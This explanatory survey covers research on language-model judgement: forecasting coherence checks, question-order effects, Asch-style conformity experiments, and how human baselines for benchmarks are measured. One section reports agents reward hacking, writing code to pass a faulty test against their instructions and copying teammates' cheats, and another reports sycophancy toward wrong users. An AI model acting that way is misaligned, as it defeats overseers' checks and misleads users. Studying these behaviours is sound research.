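In one item, three sources disagree about whether a textile plant will close. One newspaper, the Vigoum Gazette, may be careful or careless, and the model has to infer which from the records provided. The correct answers are a 25.8 per cent chance that the Gazette is careful, an 11.4 per cent chance of closure if it is careful and a 37.4 per cent chance if it is careless. The overall chance of closure is therefore 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374, or about 30.7 per cent, which is also the correct answer when the model is asked for it directly. The model answered each question in a separate conversation.

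Potash measured the gap between the two routes in log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, a scale on which going from 1 to 2 per cent counts about as much as going from 33 to 50. Near 50 per cent, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. To separate noise from lasting inconsistency, Potash asked some questions in three wordings. If $\bar r_i$ is the average gap on item $i$ over the three wordings and $\sigma^2$ is the variance between wordings, then

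$$\text{persistent incoherence}^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \bar r_i^{\,2} - \frac{\sigma^2}{3}$$

The subtraction removes the noise that remains after averaging three answers.

| | Average gap | Noise between wordings | Persistent incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.21 |
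| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.11 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.35 |

Gemini and GLM have the same average gap, but most of GLM's inconsistency changes with the wording of the question, while Gemini's persists across wordings. Averaging several answers would therefore reduce GLM's inconsistency. The estimates of persistent incoherence are rough because they come from only 57 items, and the confidence intervals for Opus, Grok and GLM include zero.

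All seven models were nearly coherent on simple items that stated every number. The gaps were largest on claims with several linked parts, where the prompt described the sources only in phrases such as "almost always correct". Haiku's average gap on these claims was 0.80. Longer reasoning did not help. The two most coherent models reasoned the least, and wordings of a question that led to longer reasoning did not lead to greater coherence.

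These results do not show whether the pull towards 50 per cent has gone, because the test is not very sensitive to it. If a person with $d = 0.25$, like the Dublin students, answered the textile question, their direct estimate would be 40.4 per cent and the one built from cases 38.8 per cent. The gap is only 0.07 in log-odds, so that person would look as coherent as GPT-6.1 Sol. Accuracy is a better guide. On the items that stated every number, the models' direct answers were off by 0.09 on average, whereas this person would be off by 0.42 on the textile question. The models therefore show little sign of a strong pull when they can calculate. On the items with verbal descriptions, their errors averaged 0.69, so a strong pull is possible there.

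### Checking forecasters that people cannot check

A human baseline is little help if a system is better than anyone available to judge it, and the outcomes of distant events may not be known for years. In 2023 Lukas Fluri and colleagues proposed checking whether such a system contradicts itself. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) report in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* that, in the 2023 study, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 failed even simple checks, such as whether the probabilities of an event and its negation add up to one.

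Paleka and colleagues used ten checks. Besides negation, they tested whether a forecaster gives a paraphrased question the same answer, rates an event at least as probable as anything that implies it, and keeps $P(X) \times P(Y \mid X)$ equal to $P(X \text{ and } Y)$. To put all ten on a common scale, they calculated how much money a trader could make from each contradiction. Suppose a forecaster gives each of two parties a 60 per cent chance of winning an election that one of them must win. A trader could sell the forecaster a $1 bet on each party for 60 cents, collect $1.20 and pay out only $1.

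The actual measure assumes a market whose prices move as people trade. For an event with probability $p$ and its negation with probability $q$, the guaranteed profit is

$$V = -2\ln\left(\sqrt{p(1-q)} + \sqrt{(1-p)q}\right)$$

Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 give a profit of about 0.01, which the researchers used as the threshold for failing a check. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 also add up to 0.1 away from 1, but they give a profit of about 0.057. The measure penalises errors near 0 and 1 more heavily because the same difference in percentage points matters more to a bettor there.

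The researchers then compared consistency with accuracy on questions whose answers were known but too recent for the models to have learned in training. They tested eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview, with different prompting methods. More consistent forecasters had better Brier scores (the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0). For some checks, including the one on conditional probabilities, the correlation was above 0.9, but for others it was weak. The researchers also published 3,000 checks on questions that will resolve in 2028, so others can test whether the link holds over longer periods.

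Even if more consistent forecasters tend to be more accurate, making one forecaster more consistent may not improve its accuracy. Paleka and colleagues built a system that adjusted a model's forecasts to remove contradictions. The adjusted forecasts did better on the consistency checks used in the adjustment but not on other checks, and they were no more accurate. Training a model to pass these checks could therefore make them unreliable as a measure of forecasting ability.

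### Coherent but wrong

Someone who gives a fair coin a 60 per cent chance of heads and a 40 per cent chance of tails is wrong, even though the two probabilities are coherent because they add up to 100 per cent. Consistency checks can prove that a set of judgements contains an error, but passing them is only weak evidence that the judgements are accurate.

Coherence guarantees accuracy only in a limited sense. For any incoherent set of probabilities, some coherent set is closer to the truth whatever happens. Suppose a forecaster gives 0.6 to an event and 0.6 to its negation. Whether or not the event happens, the squared errors add up to 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52. Changing both figures to 0.5 would cut the total to 0.50. But a coherent forecaster can still be far less accurate than this incoherent one. If the event doesn't happen, a forecaster who gave it 0.9 and its negation 0.1 has a total squared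 error of 0.81 + 0.81 = 1.62.

*Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments* found that people whose probability judgements were more coherent were also more accurate, but notes that earlier studies had generally found no such relationship.

In Potash's test, a large gap between a model's direct answer and the estimate it built from cases was a useful warning of error. Direct answers with a gap above 0.5 were two to five times as far from the truth as those with a gap of 0.1 or less. Some of this link is inevitable, because two estimates that are far apart cannot both be close to the truth. Even the coherent answers were off by 0.21 to 0.41 in log-odds, depending on the model. A gap also didn't show which estimate was more accurate. When the two disagreed badly, the estimate built from cases was usually better for Gemini, while the direct answer was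 usually better for Haiku.

### Quantum models of question order

The identities assume that one set of probabilities underlies all of a person's answers. Some psychologists reject that assumption, because answering one question can change a person's answer to the next. In September 1997 the polling company Gallup asked Americans whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore were honest and trustworthy. It asked half of them about Clinton first and the other half about Gore first.

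| Share answering yes | Asked first | Asked second |
|---|---|---|
| Clinton | 50% | 57% |
| Gore | 68% | 60% |

If people reported fixed opinions, the order would make no difference. Quantum probability theory, which physicists developed for measurements that disturb what they measure, allows for order effects. Psychologists can use it without assuming that quantum physics operates in the brain. Zheng Wang, one of the researchers behind its use in psychology, told Inside Science that people form their opinions on complex issues according to the situation.

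In the simplest quantum model, a person's state of mind is an arrow, and each possible answer is a direction. The closer the arrow is to a direction, the more probable that answer. Giving the answer turns the arrow to point that way, which changes the odds for the next question. The probability that the second answer differs from the first then depends only on the angle between the two questions' directions. That angle is the same in either order, so

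$$P(A_{yes}, B_{no}) + P(A_{no}, B_{yes}) = P(B_{yes}, A_{no}) + P(B_{no}, A_{yes})$$

where each pair lists the answers in the order the person gave them. This is the *quantum question (QQ) equality*. In words, the share of people who give two different answers should not depend on which question comes first.

The simplest model does not fit the Clinton–Gore poll, because it implies that Gore's rating after Clinton would be 50 per cent, when it was 60. But models with more directions still imply the same equality, that the share of people who give different answers about the two men is the same in either order. The poll fits this closely, with shares of 22.1 per cent in one order and 22.5 per cent in the other. *Context Effects Produced by Question Orders Reveal Quantum Nature of Human Judgments* (Wang, Solloway and colleagues, 2014) found strong support for the equality in 70 national surveys,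 each with between 651 and 3,006 participants. This result is impressive because the equality has no parameters that can be adjusted to fit the data.

The equality does not single out quantum models, however. *Open Systems, Quantum Probability, and Logic for Quantum-like Modeling* argues that classical probability allows no order effect at all, but this holds only if both orders draw on the same fixed set of answers. Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, proved that an ordinary model can produce order effects and satisfy the equality exactly. In that model, a person repeats the first answer with probability $r$ and otherwise answers the second question as if it had come first. The chance of two different answers is

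$$(1-r)\left[P(A_{yes})P(B_{no}) + P(A_{no})P(B_{yes})\right]$$

which is the same in both orders. With $r$ at about 0.55, this model gives second-position ratings of 60 per cent for Clinton and 58 for Gore, close to the actual 57 and 60. Defenders of the quantum account have a reply. The repetition model implies that order effects should be larger when the two questions' first-position ratings are further apart, and Kang reports that Wang and colleagues found almost no such relationship across their data (correlation 0.04).

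Other critics point to data that the quantum model does not fit. *Beyond-Quantum Modeling of Question Order Effects and Response Replicability in Psychological Measurements* (2015) discusses a poll about the baseball players Pete Rose and Shoeless Joe Jackson that clearly violates the equality. The model's supporters reply that this poll gave people background information, so the previous question was not the only thing that could change their minds. *Quantum-like models cannot account for the conjunction fallacy* (2016) argues that quantum explanations of the conjunction fallacy must also satisfy the equality, and rejects them based on this and other tests.

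A more basic objection is that people usually repeat their answers. Someone who says that Clinton is honest, then answers a question about Gore, will normally say again that Clinton is honest. *Quantum Models for Psychological Measurements* shows that the standard quantum model cannot combine such stable answers with order effects, because it implies that answering the question about Gore should make the answer about Clinton uncertain again. Busemeyer and Wang (2017), in *Is there a problem with quantum models of psychological measurements?*, tested this on 325 people with 12 sets of issues and report that answers did become uncertain, as the model predicts. More general quantum models can accommodate both, but some of them can also violate the equality, so adopting them would weaken the prediction that made the theory persuasive.

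Kang also tested the equality on a small version of the language model Qwen3, but could not draw a conclusion from the results. Kang used the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" in place of the shares of people giving each answer. For 17 of 18 pairs of questions, the model put nearly all its probability on one answer. Changing the labels that stood for the two answers also changed whether some pairs satisfied the equality.

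## Conformity: Asch's experiment repeated on language models

A person's answer can depend on the previous question and on what other people have just said. Solomon Asch's experiments are the standard demonstration of other people's influence, and researchers have now run many versions of them on language models.

### Asch's lines

Asch (1955), in *Opinions and Social Pressure*, described groups of seven to nine male students who compared the lengths of lines. One card showed a single line. Another showed three lines, one that matched it and two that differed from it by at least three-quarters of an inch. The students called out their choices in turn. All but one were working for Asch, and on 12 of the 18 rounds they agreed on a wrong line. The real participant sat near the end of the row, so he heard most of the others before he spoke.

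People who judge such lines on their own are wrong less than 1 per cent of the time. When the group gave a wrong answer, Asch's 123 participants agreed with it in 36.8 per cent of their judgements. About a quarter of the participants never went along with the group, while some did so almost every time.

Asch also varied the number of people who gave the wrong answer.

| Opponents | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 15 |
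|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | 3.6% | 13.6% | 31.8% | 35.1% | 35.2% | 37.1% | 35.1% | 31.2% |

Adding a second and third opponent made a large difference, but adding more made almost none. Breaking the group's unanimity mattered much more. When one other person gave the right answers, participants made only a quarter as many errors. The error rate fell to 9 per cent even when the dissenter chose a worse line than the majority.

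### Two reasons to follow a group

In interviews afterwards, some participants said they had concluded that the group was right. Others suspected the group was mistaken but went along anyway, and some wanted to hide what they took to be a defect in themselves. Deutsch and Gerard, in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955), complained that most researchers lumped such motives together. They distinguished *informational influence*, in which people treat others' answers as evidence about what is true, from *normative influence*, in which people go along to win acceptance or avoid conflict.

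Researchers can separate normative from informational influence by letting some participants answer in private. This removes most of the reason to please the group but leaves the evidence unchanged, so the resulting drop in conformity is an estimate of normative influence. *Quantifying compliance and acceptance through public and private social conformity* warns that the comparison is imperfect, because answering privately while everyone else answers aloud could itself affect behaviour.

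Informational influence is often reasonable. Suppose a question has two possible answers and you are right 90 per cent of the time, so the odds are 9 to 1 in favour of your answer. Two other people, each right 80 per cent of the time, have independently chosen the other answer. Each person's choice multiplies the odds for that answer by 4, so the odds become 16 to 9 in its favour and you should switch. Asch scripted the other answers in his experiment, so they were not independent, but the participants did not know that.

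### Later experiments on people

Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated Asch's experiment in Switzerland with five confederates and 202 usable participants, most of them women. Participants gave wrong answers 33 per cent of the time when the group did. When they earned a franc for each correct answer, the rate fell to 25 per cent.

Some of those errors may have been misjudgments of length rather than conformity. The lines differed only slightly on most of the ten rounds, and nobody judged them alone, so the experiment didn't measure how many errors occur without group pressure.

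Franzen and Mader also asked five political questions. When the group said that trade unions should have more power, 72 per cent of participants agreed, compared with 29 per cent when the group said they should not. Across the five questions, the average gap was 38 percentage points, which they describe as very close to the result for lines. But this gap combines the effect of a group saying yes with the effect of a group saying no. If the two effects were equal, each would have moved opinion by about 19 points.

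The size of Asch's effect varies between studies. Franzen and Mader cite a 1996 meta-analysis by Rod Bond and Peter Smith in which 44 close replications had an average error rate of 25 per cent. Simply Psychology's *Asch Conformity Experiment* mentions a British replication from 1980 that found almost no conformity.

### Models on questions with right answers

Researchers repeat Asch's experiment on a language model by writing the other participants' answers into the prompt. In *Conformity in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) first asked four small open models factual and reasoning questions with no other answers in the prompt. They then repeated the questions each model had answered correctly, this time after up to nine invented participants had all given the same wrong answer. All the models conformed to some extent, and conformity generally rose with the number of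 participants. When the participants gave random answers that disagreed, accuracy hardly changed in the one model tested this way, so the agreement mattered and not just the presence of other answers.

Models conformed more when they were less confident in their original answer. For one Llama model, the correlation between its accuracy in a subject and its conformity was −0.78 across 57 subjects. Informational influence predicts this pattern, since a reasoner with weak evidence should give more weight to other people's.

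The researchers also found that the models conformed less when a single sentence saying that all earlier participants had chosen B replaced the list of identical answers. The sentence gave the same information but showed the answer fewer times, so some of what looks like deference to a group may instead be a tendency to repeat a letter that has just appeared six times.

Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, tested 11 models on 3,299 harder questions, with six other participants. They measured

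$$\text{conformity rate} = \frac{\text{questions answered correctly alone but wrongly with the group}}{\text{questions answered correctly alone}}$$

For the largest model from each of five series, the conformity rate averaged 23.5 per cent when the group gave a wrong answer. It rose to 31.3 per cent when the group had answered earlier questions correctly before getting the last one wrong. Part of that increase may reflect good judgement, since it is sensible to rely more on people with a good record.

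The highest average, 47.2 per cent, came from the reverse arrangement, in which the group answered earlier questions wrongly and the last one correctly. Weng and colleagues count this as conformity too, even though the models were moving away from the group's answer. The measure also counts every change from right to wrong, including random changes.

Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, counted a model as conforming only when it gave the same wrong answer as the group. They tested 12 older open models on questions that each model had solved alone, and included a version of Asch's task with lines drawn as rows of equals signs. With seven participants against them, the models conformed 13.3 per cent of the time on average, or 6.7 per cent when they explained their reasoning first. Soffer and colleagues compare this with the 32 per cent in Asch's first report, from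 1951.

The line task shows why that comparison is loose. People answering alone almost never misjudge Asch's lines, but the smallest models answering alone picked the right line only 48 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. Many of their correct answers were probably lucky guesses, so there was little to keep the models from switching to another answer. All five models that exceeded Asch's conformity rate on this task were small.

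An ally who gave the right answer also had less effect on the models than on Asch's subjects. In Asch's 1951 experiment, one ally cut conformity from about 32 to 5.5 per cent. Among the models, one made no significant difference on average (13.3 against 14.1 per cent). The four largest models conformed slightly less, while five of the smaller ones conformed more. Small and medium-sized models mostly stopped giving the wrong answer only as the correct participants approached a majority.

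Soffer and colleagues then told each model which group it and the other participants belonged to. They cite a 1990 experiment in which people's conformity rose to 58 per cent when the majority came from their own group and fell to 8 per cent when it came from another. The models' rate likewise rose to 16.7 per cent and fell to 7.6 per cent. Even meaningless labels such as "Group Blue" and "Group Green" produced both effects.

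Conformity matters when several models check each other's work. If five models are each right 80 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 94 per cent of the time. If four of them copy the fifth, the vote is right only 80 per cent of the time. Soffer and colleagues recommend that each model commit to an answer before seeing any of the others' answers.

### Asking one model a hundred times

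In most of these experiments, researchers ask many questions once each. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) asked a few questions many times. In October 2026 they tested six current models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, on ten sentences with a missing word. In one sentence, Anna has studied for weeks but cannot shake a feeling of ____ when she sees trigonometry problems in her exam.

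The experiment had four steps:

1. Each model filled in the blank 100 times, in separate conversations. The researchers called any word that made up at least 5 per cent of the answers a preferred word.
2. Another model suggested words that the tested model had never written. Some were near in meaning to its most frequent word, some were moderately close and some were distant.
3. The tested model answered multiple-choice questions 100 times each. Every question offered two of these words and two distant fillers.
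4. The model answered each question another 100 times with 1, 2, 5 and 10 other participants. They all chose whichever word of the pair the model had chosen less often alone. The researchers call this word the distractor.

The *conformity shift* is the distractor's share of the model's answers with the group minus its share alone:

$$\Delta_n = \frac{k_n}{N_n} - \frac{k_0}{N_0}$$

Here $k_n$ is the number of times the model chose the distractor with $n$ other participants, $N_n$ is the number of valid answers, and the subscript 0 means the model answered alone. For example, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol usually completed the sentence about Anna with "dread". When alone, it never chose any of the three distractors below over "dread".

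| Distractor | Shift with 1 | With 2 | With 5 | With 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| anxiety (near) | +22 | +66 | +96 | +68 |
| unease (medium) | +2 | +28 | +36 | +43 |
| excitement (distant) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Averaged over all models and sentences, the shift depended on meaning in the same way. When the distractor was another of the model's preferred words, the shift grew from 22 percentage points with one participant to 49 with ten. With ten participants, the shift was 30 points towards near words, 24 towards medium words and 0 towards distant ones. The difference between near and medium words was not statistically significant.

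The average shifts grew as the number of participants rose to five, then changed by less than 3 points between five and ten. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou say that this contradicts the intuition that conformity should grow with group size, but Asch found a similar plateau in people, beginning at about three opponents. The experiment on models did not test three or four participants, so their plateau could also have begun there.

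All six models conformed. With ten participants, the shift towards preferred words ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Two questions produced significant shifts in the other direction. One model chose "deserted" over "empty" 43 per cent of the time when alone, but 2 per cent after ten participants had all chosen "deserted".

Rajasekaran and Vasileiou link shifts towards preferred words with informational influence, because the group may be settling a choice between answers the model already gives. They say that a shift towards a word the model never wrote is closer to normative influence. This second link is doubtful, because a model that never writes "bashful" may still treat it as a good answer when it appears on a list. GPT-6 Sol chose it over "shy" 13 per cent of the time when answering alone. The lack of any shift towards distant words is also consistent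 with informational influence, since a few strangers' votes are weak evidence for a word that fits poorly.

### Why these figures cannot be set beside Asch's

Asch's participants made almost no errors alone, so their conformity shift would be about 36 points. The two experiments measured different things, so comparing this figure with the models' shifts doesn't show that current models conform more than people do towards preferred words and slightly less towards near ones.

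Unlike a person who names the wrong line, a model that switches from "dread" to "anxiety" has not made a mistake, because both words are acceptable answers. Distant words are the closest counterpart to Asch's wrong lines, and the models did not change their answers at all in response to them. But they are not a fair match either, because the researchers asked for distant words that still made sense in the sentence.

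The human and model figures also reflect different kinds of variation. A researcher can ask a model the same question afresh 100 times to estimate how likely that model is to give each answer. A person who has heard the group name the wrong line remembers it, so they can't be tested afresh. Asch therefore averaged over many people, and his 36.8 per cent combines those who never yielded with those who nearly always did. Asking each of six models 100 times measures each model more precisely, but the sample is still six models rather than 600 participants.

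The starting point also limits how far answers can shift. A model that already chooses the distractor 41 per cent of the time can shift by at most 59 points. GPT-6 Sol shifted by that much on one question, where five participants brought the distractor's share to 100 per cent. Asch's participants started near zero, so they could shift by almost 100 points.

Comparisons within each experiment are safer than comparisons across them. In Asch's experiment, one opponent had about a tenth of the effect that seven had. In the language model experiment, one participant produced nearly half the shift towards the models' preferred words that ten produced. Asch's participants could dismiss one person's strange answer as a mistake, but a single vote for a word the model already uses is harder to dismiss.

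### Votes with no right answer

Normative influence is easier to see in questions of taste, where evidence plays a smaller role. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) told each of six models that it was in a meeting of 20 people voting on whether to display a banana or an apple in a room. The researchers gave the model a private preference for one fruit and told it that several colleagues preferred the other. In one version the ballot was secret, and in another everyone would see each person's vote.

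Four of the six models voted with their colleagues more often when the ballot was public. GPT-5.1 hardly reacted to a public ballot alone, but it conformed much more when the prompt said the vote would count in its performance review. Five models also showed informational influence, conforming more when the colleagues had seen the room and noted its colours and lighting. None of these changes affected the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B.

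The design follows human studies that compare public and private answers. Because the colleagues' opinions stay the same, the change in votes must come from the description of the ballot. This does not show that the models wanted approval. They had no colleagues or performance review, and a model predicting how an employee in such a story would vote would give the same answers. The choice was also trivial, and it is not bad reasoning to give up a slight preference for apples to avoid an argument.

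Each model voted 120 times under each condition, but Bito and colleagues set several of them to always give their most probable answer. Repeated votes from those models are nearly identical, and the results are weak evidence of how the same models would vote on other topics.

They also examined the larger Llama model's internal activity. Making the ballot public changed this activity in a different direction from telling the model that the colleagues had seen the room, at least in the early stages of processing. This suggests that the model processes the two kinds of influence differently, but the difference could also arise because one added sentence is about ballots and the other is about a room.

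### Cheating that spreads between agents

Conformity has practical consequences when models work in teams. An *AI agent* is a model that uses tools to carry out a task with little supervision. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on about 20,000 agents solving programming problems. One of the tests that checked their code was faulty, so correct code failed it. An agent could submit correct code anyway, report the fault, or cheat by writing code to pass the faulty test, which its instructions forbade.

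In the first experiment, only 7 per cent of agents cheated when working alone. Others worked in teams with a shared record of each member's code, labelled as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

Agents copied the cheat less often when it was labelled as rejected, but many still did. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced the share of agents that copied the cheat from 96 to 68 per cent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw these cheats still cheated.

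Vaid considers two explanations. An accepted cheat may act as permission, since it shows what the team tolerates. It may also supply a method, since it shows working code that passes a test no honest solution can pass. There is evidence for both. A sentence saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted led 30 of 68 lone agents to cheat, even though nobody had shown them a method. Only 4 of 68 agents cheated when they saw an empty record without that sentence. Other agents copied cheats that had been rejected, so they were using a method they had seen without any sign that the team would accept it.

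Neither explanation requires a group. Vaid tested this by presenting the same cheat either as a teammate's work or as the agent's own earlier attempt. All 84 agents copied the teammate's version, but 72 of 84 also copied the version described as their own. Attributing the cheat to a teammate increased copying somewhat, but most of the effect came from seeing the code and its label. A chat message in which the cheater recommended the cheat made no difference.

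Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the code of six neighbours, none of it labelled "accepted". One planted agent in each network cheated in every round, and 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour went on to cheat, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. Warnings from honest agents slowed the spread. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the cheating did not always carry over.

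The models differed sharply. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid did not give the task to people, so the experiments cannot show whether a team of human programmers would have done better. But they show that how a model behaves when working alone is a poor guide to how it behaves in a team. Similarly, Asch's participants would have seemed almost perfect judges of length if he had only tested them alone.

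### Sycophancy and training by approval

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with its user even when the user is wrong. It differs from conformity because the pressure comes from the user rather than a group of peers. Avena and colleagues measured it by adding a wrong opinion to their probability problems. The models' accuracy fell by 11 per cent of its original level when the user stated a wrong answer without an argument, and by 7 per cent when the user backed it with a fallacious argument written by the researchers. It fell by 34 per cent when the argument came from another model that had got the same problem wrong.

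The large drop suggests that a plausible argument misled the models, which is informational influence. If they had only been trying to please the user, the source of the argument should have mattered little. The model-written arguments came from problems that a strong model had already got wrong, so they may have contained the mistakes that other models are likely to accept.

Training on human ratings encourages sycophancy. Soffer and colleagues cite work by Mrinank Sharma and others which found that the ratings favour sycophantic answers. Suppose a chatbot is trained on scores that give an answer $a$ points for being correct and $g$ points for agreeing with the user. An answer can earn both when the user is right. When the user is wrong, it can earn only one, so training favours agreement whenever $g > a$. Raters who cannot check an answer cannot reward its accuracy, so $a$ is likely to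 be smallest on hard questions, where users most need correction.

This does not explain conformity to peers nearly as well. Soffer and colleagues point out that training does not reward a model for winning another participant's approval. Their models also conformed most to other AI systems, whereas a model trained to please people should follow human majorities most closely. Zhu and colleagues found that their models conformed less with instruction tuning than without it. Conformity was therefore present before instruction tuning, perhaps because the models had learned to imitate conforming people or to continue a repeated pattern.

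Approval also shapes people. In the kind of learning psychologists call *operant conditioning*, rewarded behaviour becomes more common. A child whose parents praise agreement may learn to agree, much as a chatbot does when raters prefer agreeable answers. Both can learn this without understanding why agreement is rewarded, and what they learn may not be what the parents or raters intended.

The likeness is weaker once training ends. People continue to receive approval and disapproval and can anticipate them, and some of Asch's participants went along with the group because they feared looking deficient in front of it. A chatbot's parameters normally stay fixed while it is in use, so a user's pleasure or annoyance cannot reward or penalize it during a conversation. All of Vaid's agents were models whose training had already ended. The word "accepted" changed their behavior because it was part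 of the text they were working from, not because anyone had rewarded them for cheating. A person may gradually stop agreeing when it no longer brings approval, but a chatbot will go on agreeing until its developers retrain it.

People can also question the reward. Asch reports that nearly all his participants, including many who had conformed, said independence was better than conformity. Some who did not conform had come to believe the group was right, but felt obliged to report what they saw.

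These differences affect the remedies. A secret ballot protects people from disapproval by hiding their answers from the group. A model has no audience to fear, so a secret ballot can only change the text it reads, which worked for some models but not others in Bito and colleagues' experiment. Changing what the raters reward addresses the cause more directly. Franzen and Mader's participants made fewer errors when paid for correct answers, and developers can do something similar in training wherever they can check the answer. The check has to be sound, however, because rewarding a model for passing a faulty test teaches it to pass the test rather than to answer correctly.

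## Elementary questions: how a human baseline is measured

Several of the tests described so far, including those by Kraishan and by Richardson and colleagues, have no human baseline of their own. When researchers do collect one, the result depends on which questions they keep, whom they ask and how they count the answers.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes many of these choices in detail. Its test, which Google DeepMind released in November 2026, has 544 questions that most people should find easy but that strong models sometimes get wrong. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam. Another shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word.

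### From 315 questions to 136

The questions come in families. Each family has an original question, called the *seed*, and several *variants* that change the names, wording or layout but need the same skill. Another variant in the neon sign family asks for the colour of every vowel in a phrase.

Kelly and colleagues built the test and its human baseline in five steps:

1. They wrote new seeds and tried each one four times on each of five models. They kept a seed only if at least one answer was wrong, and only if the task was easy to explain and needed no special knowledge. Each variant also had to make at least one model fail. This left 315 complete families.
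2. Four people independently answered each seed at their own pace, with pen and paper or a plain scratchpad. They could not use a calculator, the web or a language model, and nobody answered a question they had written or reviewed. Of their 1,260 answers, 80.3 per cent were correct. The median time per question was 1.5 minutes.
3. The researchers dropped 64 families because fewer than three of the four people had solved the seed.
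4. They dropped another 115 families after an audit found faults such as ambiguous pictures or wrong reference answers.
5. They removed one variant from each remaining family, which left 136 families of four questions each.

On the 136 remaining seeds, people gave 494 correct answers out of 544, or 90.8 per cent. All four people solved 86 of these seeds, and three of the four solved the other 50.

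The published figures imply that step 3 produced the whole rise from 80.3 to 90.8 per cent. People had answered correctly only 39 per cent of the time on the 64 seeds the researchers dropped in that step, and 90.8 per cent of the time on the other 251. The audit then removed almost half of those 251 without changing the average.

### Right once and right every time

Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models and asked each one every question six times, in separate conversations. Each independently sampled answer is a *rollout*. If $c$ of a model's $n$ rollouts on a question are correct, then

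$$\text{pass@1} = \frac{c}{n} \qquad\qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}4 = \frac{\binom{c}{4}}{\binom{n}{4}}$$

*Pass@1* is the chance that a single attempt is correct. *Pass^4* is the chance that four attempts at the same question are all correct. It is estimated as the share of all possible sets of four from the six rollouts that contain only correct answers. *Family pass^4* is the product of the pass^4 scores of a family's four questions. It estimates the chance that the model gets all 16 attempts right, four at each question.

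Suppose a model answers each of the four questions in a family six times. It gets three of them right every time and the fourth right five times, so its average pass@1 is 23/24, or 95.8 per cent. There are 15 ways to pick four of the fourth question's six rollouts, and five of them leave out the wrong answer, so that question's pass^4 is 5/15, or one-third. The other three questions each have a pass^4 of 1, so the family pass^4 is 1 × 1 × 1 × 1/3, or 33 per cent. If the model had answered the fourth question correctly only three times, any four of its rollouts would include a wrong answer, and the family would score zero.

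Across the 12 best models, 61 to 85 per cent of the families with any wrong answers had them on only one of the four questions.

The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 97.8 per cent on pass@1 and 92.4 per cent on family pass^4. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind on pass@1 but 29.4 points behind on family pass^4, which magnifies small differences in accuracy because it requires 16 correct answers in a row.

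In nearly every family, each model gave at least one correct answer. Kelly and colleagues conclude that models usually have the ability these questions need but do not use it consistently, a gap between competence and performance. But one correct answer in 16 is weak evidence of ability, since it could be a lucky guess. About half of the shortfall in family pass^4 came from questions that a model got wrong all six times. Noise can explain answers that change between attempts, but six failures out of six suggest that something about that question makes the model fail.

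### How reliable are people?

The 90.8 per cent figure is a human pass@1. Nobody answered the same question twice or answered a variant, so the study has no human pass^4 or family pass^4 to compare with the models' scores.

All four people solved 86 seeds, or 63 per cent of the total. Four different people answered each seed once, so this figure mixes differences between people with the slips each person makes. It is therefore not equivalent to a model's pass^4, which comes from one system answering each seed repeatedly.

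A calculation shows why the missing measurement matters. Suppose, for illustration, that a person has a 90.8 per cent chance of getting each attempt right, whatever happens on the others. The chance of getting 16 in a row right would be $0.908^{16}$, or about 21 per cent. The same calculation for the models gives results far below their actual scores.

| | Pass@1 | All 16 right if errors were independent | Family pass^4 |
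|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 70% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 49% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 34% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 23% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 1% | 25.6% |
| People (seeds only) | 90.8% | 21% | Not measured |

Claude Opus 5.5 has almost the same pass@1 as people, but its family pass^4 is nearly three times what it would be if its errors were independent. Its mistakes cluster on certain questions, so it gets many other families entirely right.

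People's mistakes probably cluster too. Someone who misunderstands an instruction is likely to misunderstand it again, and a careful person is likely to be careful on every question. People may also remember their earlier answers and repeat them. These effects would raise the human figure above 21 per cent. Boredom and fatigue could lower it. People often change their answers to repeated questions, at least when choosing between gambles.

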